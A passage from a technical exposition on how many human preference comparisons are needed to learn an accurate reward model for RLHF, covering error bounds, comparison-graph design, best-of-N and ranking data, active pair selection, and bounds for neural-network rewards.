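For a reward model with d = 4,096 weights and a target semi-norm error of 0.1, the lemma requires n = d/(0.01 γ²) = 409,600/γ², if we set C = 1 and ignore the terms in δ and λ. An error of 0.1 changes the predicted choice probability by about 2.5 percentage points when the two responses are nearly equal.

If LB = 1, the required number of comparisons is about 11 million with the printed formula for γ and 37 million with the corrected one. If LB = 5, it is about 9 billion and 200 trillion, respectively. The 40 million pairs of Skywork-Reward-V2 would be enough under the corrected formula if LB = 1, but then no response could be preferred to another more than 88 percent of the time, which is hard to believe when one answer is correct and the other is obviously false.

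For wide reward ranges, the bound can exceed the largest possible error. With 40 million comparisons and LB = 5, the corrected lemma gives a bound of 223, but the learned and true reward differences both lie between −10 and 10, so they cannot be more than 20 apart. With 33,000 rankings and LB = 1, the lemma gives 3.4, which is only slightly below the largest possible error of 4.

The unspecified C makes all these figures uncertain. It multiplies the error, so the required number of comparisons grows with its square. If C were 2, the 11 million would become 42 million, and if it were 10, about a billion. Fortunately, the derivation suggests that C = 1 is about right when Σ_D is invertible. The factor 2/γ and the average squared gradient of at most d/(4n) combine to √d/(γ√n), with no constant left over. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement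 Learning from Human Feedback*, publish a bound with explicit constants that agrees. With λ = 0, it replaces d + log(1/δ) by

d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ)

and needs no further constant. For 4,096 weights and δ = 0.05 this comes to about 4,350, or 6 percent more than d.

The lemma's bound is much looser than necessary when γ is small, though. In the one-pair example, the standard error was 1/√n divided by the square root of the slope, whereas the lemma divides by the slope itself. The difference comes from the step that replaced p(1 − p) with its largest value, 1/4. When one response nearly always wins, the loss curves very little, but the gradient also contains little noise because the choices are very predictable. The lemma's bound accounts only for the low curvature.

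The large-sample theory accounts for both. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, as n grows, the distribution of θ̂ approaches a normal distribution around θ*, with a covariance that depends on the actual slopes. The average squared semi-norm error is therefore at most about d/(γn) for large n. The table shows how many comparisons are needed under each formula, again for 4,096 weights and an error of 0.1.

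| Largest reward difference | Highest choice probability | Comparisons by the lemma, C = 1 | Comparisons by the large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 11 million | 2.1 million |
| 2 | 88% | 37 million | 3.9 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 9.3 billion | 62 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 200 trillion | 9 billion |

The last column is still for the worst case, where every compared pair has the largest possible difference. If all the pairs were nearly tied, 1.6 million comparisons would be enough. Real datasets presumably fall between these two cases.

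But the large-sample formula is not guaranteed to be accurate at any particular n. As Chardon and colleagues point out, the classical theory holds d and θ* fixed while n grows, and does not establish how large n must be. The formula might require more data than anyone has. They review attempts to close this gap, which measure error by how much the log loss on new data exceeds its minimum. One earlier bound, which holds for a wide range of feature distributions, has the form e^(cB)d/n, where c is a constant and B is essentially the length of θ*. For Gaussian features, later work replaced the exponential with B³, and Chardon and colleagues improve on that.

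A Gaussian distribution helps because many of its feature differences are nearly at right angles to θ*, so many pairs are close in reward even when θ* is long. Without a condition like this on the features, some exponential dependence on the length of θ* is unavoidable. The huge numbers in the table are therefore partly an artifact of the proof and partly a real effect of asking people about pairs where the answer is obvious.

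### Why no method can do much better than d/n

A better estimator might in principle need fewer comparisons than maximum likelihood. Shah and colleagues show that the possible gain is limited. In their setting there are d items, each with its own unknown score, and people compare pairs of items. This is a linear reward model in which each item has a feature of its own. Once n is large enough, every estimator has some set of true scores for which its average squared semi-norm error is at least

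c × d/n,

where c depends on the range of the scores and the amount of noise in the choices. Maximum likelihood achieves the same rate. If the range and noise stay fixed, it is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

The reason is that small changes in the true scores barely affect the data. If the true parameters shift in one direction by a semi-norm distance of about 1/√n, the n choices have nearly the same probabilities as before, so no method can reliably detect the shift. The same holds in roughly d separate directions. An estimator will guess wrongly in a fair share of them, and each wrong guess adds about 1/n to the squared error.

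Shah and colleagues also compare this with asking people for numerical ratings. Under their assumptions, the error again scales as d/n and only the constants differ. Ratings may be more or less noisy than comparisons, but the amount of data needed for a given error still grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

The upper and lower bounds do not agree on how the error depends on the range of rewards. As the range widens, the upper bound of Shah and colleagues grows and their lower bound shrinks, so the two together give little information about how many comparisons a wide range requires. The lower bound also describes the worst case over all possible score vectors. If the true reward has some simple structure, a method that looks for this structure can do better.

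### When only a few features matter

Perhaps only a few of the 4,096 features affect people's choices. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study the case in which at most k of the d weights in θ* are nonzero. The best achievable squared semi-norm error is then of order

k log(d/k)/n.

The factor k comes from estimating the nonzero weights, and the logarithm comes from having to identify which weights are nonzero. With d = 4,096 and k = 50, k log(d/k) is about 220, roughly a nineteenth of d.

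The method that reaches this rate fits a separate model for every possible choice of k features and keeps the best one, which is computationally infeasible for 50 out of 4,096 features. A practical alternative adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues prove that the squared error of this alternative is of order √(k log d/n) in general, and improves to k log d/n if the features are not so strongly correlated that one small group of them can be mistaken for another.

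The better rate doesn't always give a better guarantee at realistic sizes. Yao and colleagues give explicit constants for their slow but optimal method. When the largest reward difference is 1, their bound on the squared error is about 1,300 × 220/n for k = 50. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would then take nearly 30 million comparisons, more than the 11 million that the ordinary bound requires with C = 1. With these constants, the sparse bound requires fewer comparisons only if about 14 or fewer weights are nonzero. The constants in both bounds are probably loose.

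Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained only the last layer of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 features, on human comparisons of assistant responses. The penalty raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by at least 3 percent. When they trained all the layers and penalised only the last one, the gain was 0.9 percent. The last-layer model used 4.5 percent of the features after 800 comparisons and 7.5 percent after 3,200. Some increase is expected because the penalty weakens as the data grow, but the increase also means that the experiment does not identify a fixed small set of features behind people's choices. Sparsity also depends on the choice of features, since a reward that uses three features in one representation may use every feature after a rotation that leaves all scores unchanged.

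Sparsity may favour a separate reward model over direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the policy's own probabilities as the reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two-token responses, where the true reward depends on only k features of the first token, plus a simple term for the pair. A reward model scores the finished response, so its weights for the first token can be sparse. A policy must choose the first token before the second, so its score for the first token has to include the value of whatever is likely to follow. In the example, this extra term involves many features.

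The squared error of DPO is at least of order d/n, whereas the error of a reward model trained with the practical penalty is at most of order √(k log d/n). Shi and colleagues conclude that the reward model can reach moderate accuracy with about k log d comparisons, while DPO needs about d. But d/n falls faster than √(k log d/n) as n grows. With d = 4,096 and k = 50, and ignoring constants, the two are equal at about 40,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, the theoretical advantage over DPO holds only for the method that searches all possible sets of features.

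The example is also artificial and fixes the weights for the second token at their true values. But Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons. Separate reward learning did better than DPO as the data became scarcer.

### Does the bound go to zero?

In their paper on the tighter bound, Chen and colleagues object that the lemma of Zhu and colleagues does not guarantee that the error vanishes, even for a linear reward. If λ is positive, the lemma's bound approaches C√λ × B rather than zero as n grows.

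This is correct for a fixed λ, but nothing requires λ to be fixed. The lemma holds for every positive λ, so one can choose a smaller value for a larger dataset. Zhu and colleagues say so in their Remark 3.4. They suggest

λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n),

which makes the two terms under the square root equal. The bound becomes C√2 × √[(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)], which goes to zero at the usual rate and is only 41 percent larger than it would be without the second term. If Σ_D is invertible, λ can simply be zero. Yao and colleagues likewise treat the term as harmless because λ can be arbitrarily small.

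The bound that Chen and colleagues propose for the linear case depends on α, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D. It multiplies the error by (λ + α)/α and applies only if α is positive. But Σ_D is then invertible, so the original lemma holds with λ = 0 and its bound also goes to zero. The advantage of the new bound is its explicit constant. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that earlier bounds for linear rewards, including that of Zhu and colleagues, converge to zero. Their complaint is stronger for neural networks, where the corresponding bound contains a term that no choice of λ removes.

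Their assumptions limit the length of the parameter vectors to B, so the error can never be longer than 2B. This contradicts their argument that if α is zero, the error in the untested directions can grow without limit, which would make every such bound meaningless.

A shrinking λ is still a concern because λ appears on both sides of the inequality. In the earlier example, all comparisons varied in accuracy and none in brevity, with θ* = (1, 1) and θ̂ = (1, −1). The squared distance on the left of the lemma is then 4λ, which falls from 0.04 to 0.0004 as λ goes from 0.01 to 0.0001, even though the learned weight on brevity is as wrong as before. In directions where the comparisons don't vary, the bound goes to zero only because the distance gives those directions less and less weight. How large the error in those directions can be depends on which responses people compare.

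Shrinking λ is also harmless only if the features are exact. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that cannot see the full state of its environment and computes the features from an imperfect estimate of it.

That paper's bound on the parameter error adds three terms: the same statistical term as before, a term proportional to √λ, and a term proportional to the feature error divided by √λ. The last term grows as λ shrinks, so the best λ balances it against the second. Even with that λ, the bound cannot fall below an amount proportional to the square root of the feature error, however many comparisons people make.

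## How the choice of comparisons changes the error

Zhu and colleagues bound the average error over the pairs that people compared. For a given range of rewards, the bound depends only on the number of comparisons n and the number of weights d. The error on other pairs also depends on which pairs people compared, so two datasets of the same size can produce reward models that are equally accurate on the pairs they were trained on but differ greatly in accuracy on the rest.

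### The comparison graph

The effect is easiest to see when there are d items, each with its own unknown score and no shared features. Draw a point for each item and a line between any two items that people compared, weighted by that pair's share of the comparisons. This is the comparison graph. Its Laplacian is the matrix

L = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where xᵢ has a 1 for one of the two compared items, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. As Zhu and colleagues note, L is simply the data covariance Σ_D for this case.

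Suppose that half of the comparisons set answer A against B and the other half set B against C. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0.5 and 1.5. One eigenvalue is always zero because adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. The second-smallest, λ₂, corresponds to an error that raises A's score and lowers C's by the same amount. If that amount is 1, the score differences between A and B and between B and C are each wrong by 1, but the difference between A and C is wrong by 2. If people compare all three pairs equally often, λ₂ rises to 1. It falls to zero when the items split into groups with no comparisons between them.

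In their Theorem 2, Shah and colleagues prove that the squared Euclidean error of the maximum likelihood estimate is at most of order

d/(λ₂n).

If the score errors add up to zero, their squared semi-norm is at least λ₂ times their squared Euclidean length. Dividing the semi-norm bound of order d/n by λ₂ therefore gives a bound of order d/(λ₂n) on the squared Euclidean error.

If people compare all 4,950 pairs of 100 items equally often, λ₂ is 2/99 and d/λ₂ is 4,950. No design has a larger λ₂, because the eigenvalues of L always add up to 2 and this design splits that total evenly among the 99 nonzero ones. If the items instead form a chain and people compare only neighbours, λ₂ drops to about 0.00001 and d/λ₂ rises to about 10 million, so the upper bound is some 2,000 times larger for the same number of comparisons.

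The lower bound confirms only part of this contrast. When people compare all pairs, the upper and lower bounds are both of order d²/n. For the chain, the upper bound is of order d⁴/n and the lower bound is of order d³/n. The chain's error is therefore larger by a factor of at least order d, and possibly as much as order d².

The large-sample formula from maximum likelihood theory is more exact. Suppose that all 100 items are nearly tied and people make a million comparisons. In the chain, each neighbouring pair receives about 10,000 comparisons, and the standard error of its score difference is 0.02. The estimated difference between the two ends is the sum of 99 such estimates and has a standard error of 0.2. If people compare all pairs instead, each pair receives only about 200 direct comparisons, which alone would give a standard error of 0.14. But each pair is also compared indirectly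 through each of the other 98 items, and combining the direct and indirect evidence reduces the standard error to 0.02 for every pair.

The table gives the same calculation for several designs. The last column is the expected squared error added up over all 100 scores.

| Which pairs people compare | d/λ₂ | Total squared error after a million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | 0.020 |
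| One central item with each of the others | 9,900 | 0.039 |
| All pairs within two groups of 50, plus one pair linking the groups | 6.4 million | 0.27 |
| Neighbours in a ring | 2.5 million | 0.33 |
| Neighbours in a chain | 10 million | 0.66 |

The average error over the compared pairs is 0.02 in all five designs, so the data semi-norm can't be used to tell them apart. The chain's total error is 34 times that of the complete design, far less than the factor of 2,000 in the upper bound. The bound is so much larger because it allows for all the error to lie in the worst direction, but real errors are spread over every direction.

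Shah and colleagues conjectured that the best achievable error is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over all the nonzero eigenvalues, which the last column reflects. They proved this for people who rate the difference between two items numerically, but not for people who only pick the better one. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) reached a closely related result for Bradley-Terry choices. It treats the graph as an electrical circuit in which each compared pair is a resistor, so the resistance between two items adds up along a chain of comparisons and falls when there are parallel routes. Once people have compared each pair often enough, the relative error in the estimated qualities grows with the square root of the graph's resistance, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. *Minimax Rate for Learning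 From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model* (2020), by the same three researchers, removed the logarithmic gap and showed that a fast weighted least-squares method reaches the best rate.

Comparing only some of the pairs can give most of the benefit of comparing them all. Shah and colleagues recommend expander graphs for small budgets. In an expander, each item is compared with only a few others, but the graph has no bottleneck, so the error is of the same order as when all pairs are compared. Comparing every item with one central item also works well in theory. But if the central item is much better or worse than the rest, nearly every choice is predictable and provides little information.

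They also tested five designs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 140 workers for each of three tasks: judging the areas of circles, people's ages from photographs, and distances between cities. The complete design generally gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest. They caution that such results can change when real choices depart from the assumed model.

### Margin and connectivity

Language model responses share features, so a comparison between two responses also affects the scores of responses that nobody compared. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends the graph analysis to this case with two quantities.

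The margin of a pair is the difference in reward between its two responses. A reward model orders the pair correctly whenever its error in this difference is smaller than the true margin.

Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs constrain the reward on the responses where it will be used. For any two reward functions f and g that the model could represent, we divide their mean squared disagreement about the margins of the compared pairs by the variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all f and g. If it is near zero, two reward functions can agree almost perfectly on the training comparisons and still disagree widely in use. For 100 separate items that all count equally, connectivity equals 100λ₂, which is about 2 when people compare all pairs and 0.001 for the chain.

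Pukdee and colleagues also define a version of connectivity for any set of test pairs, with the disagreement on those pairs in the denominator. For a linear reward, this is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the training pairs relative to that of the test pairs. Suppose that 99 percent of training pairs differ by one unit of accuracy and 1 percent by one unit of brevity, while test pairs are split evenly between the two. The ratio is 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, for accuracy and 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, for brevity. Connectivity is the smaller ratio, 0.02, so the mean squared error on the test pairs can be up to 50 times that on the training pairs.

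Their error bound holds for any class of reward functions with values between −B and B. If the class contains the true reward, then with probability at least 1 − δ the mean squared error in the margins of test pairs is at most a constant times

(1/connectivity) × (1/γ) × [complexity + M √(log(2/δ)/n)],

where M = log(1 + e^(2B)) is the largest possible loss on one comparison and γ is the curvature constant for a reward difference of 2B. The complexity term measures how well the class can fit random labels on the n compared pairs. The general version, in their Appendix C, adds terms for a true reward outside the class.

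The bound covers neural networks as well as linear rewards, but it shrinks slowly as comparisons are added. It applies to the squared error, and its complexity term typically shrinks like 1/√n for n comparisons, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. For a linear reward, dividing the square of Zhu and colleagues' bound by the connectivity gives a faster rate, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

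A bound on the mean squared error also guarantees a minimum accuracy. Suppose the bound is 0.1, and 90 percent of test pairs have a true margin of at least 1. At most 10 percent of pairs can then have an error of 1 or more, so the reward model orders at least 80 percent of pairs correctly. If connectivity were half as large, the bound would double to 0.2 and the guaranteed accuracy would fall to 70 percent.

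Larger margins don't always improve the guarantee, because stretching all the rewards also makes people's choices more predictable, which lowers γ. Going from a margin of 1 to 2 quadruples the squared error that a pair tolerates and divides the slope of the logistic function by 1.9. Going from 1 to 5 multiplies the tolerance by 25 but divides the slope by 30, so the guarantee gets slightly worse.

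Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors on artificial data with 16 items, using a small neural network as the true reward. They first replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest margins and raised accuracy, especially when there were few comparisons. They then varied how the rejected responses were chosen. Connectivity was 3.3 when all responses were equally likely, 0.03 when nearly all the rejected ones were very poor, and 0.006 when nearly all were very good. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. One would expect this of a worst-case measure, since the true reward may not lie in the badly covered direction.

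A test on real data used four linear reward models built on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained on 10,000 pairs from a different preference dataset. All four were evaluated on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, which were labeled by a Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless dialogue) | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
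| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 0.0015 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | 11.3 | 0.0009 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-related datasets despite its smaller margins, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its higher connectivity. But four datasets are not much evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF was no less accurate than HH-RLHF despite having a smaller margin and lower connectivity. The connectivity values also look unreliable. By definition, the value should be about 1 when training and test pairs come from the same source, but UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 on its own test set, lower than SHP's value. Part of the reason may be that connectivity depends on a smallest eigenvalue over thousands of features, which is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs.

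### Picking the best of N responses

Developers often generate N responses to a prompt, have a person or another model pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show that a larger N increases the margins but reduces connectivity. They assume the judge always picks the response with the highest true reward. In the version easiest to analyse, the rejected response is drawn separately at random.

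Suppose a model gives four different answers with equal probability. With N = 2 and unlimited data, the learned reward is 0.34 higher for the best answer than for the second best, and 1.10 higher for the third best than for the worst. With N = 8, these margins are 2.2 and 5.5. The margins are the same whether the best answer is slightly or vastly better than the second best, because the true reward affects the learned reward only through the ranking of the answers. The learned reward orders the answers correctly, but the sizes of its differences depend on N and on how often the model gives each answer.

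As N grows, the weaker answers are compared with each other less and less. The two worst answers are paired in 1 of every 12 comparisons when N = 2, but in only 1 of every 768 when N = 8. For larger N, nearly every comparison involves the best answer, so the comparison graph approaches a star centered on that answer.

How much this increases the error depends on how the rejected response is chosen. A star is not a bad design. With equally likely answers, its λ₂ is half that of the complete design (see the table of designs), so connectivity falls no further than that. If developers always pair the best response with the worst of N, the graph shrinks towards a single edge between the best and worst answers as N grows, and the evidence about the answers in between disappears.

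In experiments on artificial data, large N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent. On UltraFeedback prompts, with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge, large N again helped when there were few pairs, but small N matched it with more pairs and never did better.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when human labels are scarce, but whether this helps depends on how much work each label takes. In their UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Finding the best of N responses by tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. The paper says at most log₂N, which is the number of rounds. With tournaments, the 2,048 pairs would take about 31,000 human comparisons and 33,000 generated responses, against 8,192 comparisons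 and 16,000 responses for N = 2. A large N saves labour only if a person can pick the best of 16 responses almost at a glance, which may be possible with images but hardly with long texts.

Developers can also change the mix of responses they draw from. The learned margin between two responses grows faster with N if the model often produces responses of intermediate quality. For safety, the distinction between harmful and acceptable answers matters most, so Pukdee and colleagues predict that adding mediocre answers will help. On PKU-SafeRLHF with N = 4, accuracy improved most when they added responses from around the 15th percentile of reward, and it dropped substantially when they added responses from around the 85th.

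### Rankings of several responses

A ranking of K responses also produces many comparisons at once. The usual model is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry. It assumes that a person picks a favourite from all K responses, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a remaining response is proportional to exp(reward). If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the best is picked first with probability 0.67 and the middle one is then picked over the worst with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking is correct with probability 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49.

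Developers can fit this full likelihood, or they can split each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The finite-sample error bounds of Zhu and colleagues are smaller for splitting, but probably only because of a loose proof. Their Theorem 4.3 shows that the full likelihood has the smaller large-sample variance.

The theorem does not give the size of the advantage, but we can calculate it for nearly tied responses. Picking a favourite from m responses carries as much information as 2(1 − 1/m) independent comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Adding this up over the stages of a ranking of K responses gives 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K). A similar calculation for splitting the ranking into pairs gives 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)).

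| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in independent comparisons, full likelihood | Worth when split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting therefore needs only about 6 percent more rankings than the full likelihood for K = 4 and 14 percent more for K = 9. The overlap between pairs matters far more. Even if all of InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings had contained nine responses, the resulting 1.2 million pairs would have carried only as much information as about 400,000 independent comparisons. The full likelihood also relies on a stronger assumption, which may fail if people choose their favourite carefully and order the rest hastily.

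If people only name their favourite, they give less information than two comparisons would, however many responses they read. Shah and colleagues find that the number of options changes only the constant in the error, not how the error depends on d and n. They also cite advice from psychology to offer no more than about seven options. The large gains from best-of-N data therefore depend on assuming that the judge makes no mistakes.

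### Choosing which pairs to ask about

With a linear reward, a developer can calculate which comparison would help most before anyone makes it. Let z be the feature difference between two candidate responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in their learned reward difference is at most

√(zᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹z) × ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ_D + λI).

The lemma of Zhu and colleagues limits the second factor. The first factor is large when past comparisons provide little information about the direction z, so Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people about the pair for which this factor is largest. Take the example where 99 percent of comparisons tested accuracy and 1 percent tested brevity, with λ close to zero. The factor is about 1 for a pair differing by one unit of accuracy and 10 for a pair differing by one unit of brevity, so the next question should be about brevity.

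*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an algorithm that selects the prompt and both responses. The theoretical version of the algorithm weights each past comparison by the slope of the logistic function at the current estimate of the reward difference, so obvious comparisons count for less. About 38 comparisons with an estimated difference of 5 provide as much information as one near-tie.

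They prove that after T comparisons, the regret on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√(γT), apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the reward. They also construct a case where picking prompts at random fails. All prompts but one test the same feature direction, and the remaining prompt tests a different one. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random comparisons, there is at least a 98 percent chance that the remaining prompt never comes up and all the choices agree. The fitted reward then picks the wrong response for that prompt, with a loss of 9.2.

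The loss in this example is large only because Das and colleagues measure regret on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, it is 0.0009. The example also requires far fewer comparisons than prompts, and a random sample would eventually include the missing prompt. Still, a rare prompt can matter a great deal if it is a request for something dangerous.

Das and colleagues found that active selection greatly reduced the data a reward model needed. They trained reward models based on GPT-2 to prefer positive film reviews, using pairs from a pool of 5,000. A model trained on an actively chosen 5 percent of the pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40 percent. They then trained one policy with a reward model from an actively chosen 10 percent of the pairs and another with a reward model from a random 40 percent. The first policy won 60 percent of the comparisons between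 them. Active selection had the same win rate on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues with the language model gemma-2b, where each method used 2,000 pairs.

The theorem does not explain these savings. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 features, so with 250 comparisons d/√T is already 49, and the factor for γ makes the bound larger. The practical algorithm also drops the weighting by slope to run faster. In both experiments, the preferences came from other models, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human annotators. Das and colleagues also built the dialogue training set so that more than half of its pairs were close calls, to show the value of careful selection. Careful selection may help less on a typical dataset.

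Later work has kept the weighting. According to Pukdee and colleagues, Shen and colleagues (2025) select comparisons by their Fisher information, which combines the feature difference with the slope at the current estimate. This rule favours pairs that are unfamiliar and hard to predict, but early in training it depends on a reward estimate that may be badly wrong. Connectivity avoids this problem because it depends only on the compared pairs, the test responses and the class of rewards. For the same reason, it weights an obvious comparison as heavily as a close one.

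## Error bounds for neural network reward models

Developers usually train every layer of a reward model, so the reward is no longer a weighted sum of fixed features. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to this case, but their bound then includes a constant that remains however much data is used. Chen and colleagues remove the constant, but only under conditions that, as stated, no network with a hidden layer satisfies. Bounds on the error in the learned function, rather than in its parameters, need fewer conditions.

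### What changes when the reward is nonlinear

For comparison i, let qᵢ(θ) be the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second. Let eᵢ(θ) be the observed choice (1 if the person picked the first response, 0 otherwise) minus its predicted probability σ(qᵢ(θ)). In the linear model, the gradient of qᵢ is the feature difference zᵢ, whatever θ is. In a network, the gradient ∇qᵢ(θ) changes with θ, and the data covariance uses its value at the true parameter:

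Σ_D = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇qᵢ(θ*) ∇qᵢ(θ*)ᵀ.

The proof for linear rewards relied on the training loss curving upwards in every direction that the comparisons tested. For a network, the second derivative of the loss in a direction v is

(1/n) Σᵢ σ′(qᵢ)(v·∇qᵢ)² − (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ (vᵀ∇²qᵢ v),

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and ∇²qᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of qᵢ. The first sum has the same form as before. The second is zero for a linear reward, but for a network it can have either sign, so the loss can curve downwards.

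A one-parameter example shows the effect. Suppose people compare a single pair of responses, where the first has reward θ² and the second has reward 0, and θ* = 1. People then pick the first response 73 percent of the time. With unlimited data, the second derivative of the loss is 0.79 at θ = 1 but −0.46 at θ = 0. The loss has two equally low minima, at 1 and −1, and a local maximum at 0. If training ends at −1, every reward is correct even though θ̂ ≠ θ*.

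For a linear reward, the data semi-norm is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference. For a network, it also approximates that error, but only when θ̂ is close to θ*. In the example, the gradient at θ* = 1 is 2, so θ̂ = −1 is at semi-norm distance 4 from θ* even though its reward error is zero. If θ* were 0, the gradient there would be 0, and every θ̂ would be at distance 0 however wrong its reward was.

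Training a neural network is also less reliable. The loss of a linear reward model is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. A network's training may stop at a higher loss, but the parameter bounds of both Zhu and Chen assume that training reaches the minimum.

### The constant that more data does not remove

Zhu and colleagues assume that for all parameter vectors of length at most B, the reward of any response is at most b₀ in size, its gradient has length at most b₁, and its matrix of second derivatives has norm at most b₂. Their Theorem A.2 then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

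‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C √[ (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + b₂/γ + b₁b₂B) B² ],

where γ is the curvature constant for a reward difference of 2b₀. A linear reward has b₂ = 0, and the formula reduces to the earlier lemma. Otherwise, the terms b₂/γ and b₁b₂B remain however large n is, and choosing a smaller λ doesn't help.

The term b₂/γ comes from the new sum in the second derivative. Each eᵢ is at most 1 in size and each ∇²qᵢ has norm at most 2b₂, so in the direction of the error Δ = θ̂ − θ* the sum is at most 2b₂‖Δ‖². This bound is pessimistic because it covers the case where every eᵢ is as large as possible and no terms cancel. Since ‖Δ‖ is at most 2B, the bound becomes 8b₂B², and dividing by γ gives a multiple of b₂B²/γ. The term b₁b₂B accounts for the change in the gradients between θ* and θ̂.

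In the one-parameter example with B = 1, we have b₀ = 1, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 2. With C = 1, the bound never falls below 4.8. If training ends at −1, the actual semi-norm error is 4, so the constant is not only the result of a loose proof. No bound on the distance to θ* can go to zero as long as the allowed parameters include a second perfect solution.

The constant is small only for rewards that are almost linear. With b₁ = B = 1 and reward differences of up to 2, reducing it to 0.1 would require b₂ below about 0.001.

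Zhu and colleagues left open how to get a bound that goes to zero for nonlinear rewards, but they proved that θ* still minimises the expected loss. The expected loss of any θ exceeds the minimum by the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and those that θ predicts. This divergence is zero at θ* and at every other θ that predicts the same probabilities, such as θ = −1 in the example.

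### A bound that goes to zero

Chen and colleagues use the fact that eᵢ averages to zero at θ* if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Near θ*, the new sum should therefore shrink as comparisons accumulate. They checked this in a toy problem with two parameters and four possible trajectories. Averaged over 100 runs, the norm of the sum fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Their proof keeps the assumptions of Zhu and colleagues and adds two limits on the matrix of second derivatives. No entry may exceed c₁ in absolute value or change by more than c₂ per unit of distance the parameters move. The smallest eigenvalue α of Σ_D must also be positive, as in their linear bound.

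The first step is to bound the new sum at θ*. Each of its d² entries is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so with high probability none is larger in magnitude than c₁√(8 log(2d²/δ)/n). A d × d matrix can stretch a vector by at most d times its largest entry in magnitude, so this one stretches a vector by at most dc₁√(8 log(2d²/δ)/n). Away from θ*, each entry can grow by at most b₁c₁ + 2c₂ per unit of distance. The change in the gradients can add up to another 8γb₁b₂ per unit.

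These limits involve the Euclidean length of Δ, whereas the rest of the proof uses the semi-norm. The data covariance is at least the eigenvalue α in every direction, so the Euclidean length of Δ is at most its semi-norm divided by √α. Without this step, an error in a direction the data don't cover could outweigh all the other terms in the inequality.

Write D for the semi-norm error. With λ = 0, the pieces combine into a quadratic inequality,

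a₂D² − a₁D + a₀ ≥ 0,

where

- a₀ = √[(d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n] is the noise in people's choices,
- a₁ = γ − (dc₁/α) √(8 log(2d²/δ)/n) is the curvature of the loss, reduced by the noise in the new sum,
- a₂ = (8γb₁b₂ + b₁c₁d + 2c₂d)/α^(3/2) measures how far the reward is from linear.

The proof leaves out a factor of 1/2 in the Taylor expansion, but it also overestimates the noise by a factor of 2, so the result stands.

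The inequality allows small and large values of D but none in between. Suppose a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001. Then D is either at most 0.011 or at least 0.089. With 100 times as many comparisons, a₀ falls to 0.0001, and D is either at most 0.001 or at least 0.099, if we ignore the small change in a₁. If a₀ were above 0.0025, the inequality would allow every value of D, so the theorem requires a minimum number of comparisons.

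Theorem 1 gives the upper end of the small range:

D ≤ [a₁ − √(a₁² − 4a₀a₂)]/(2a₂).

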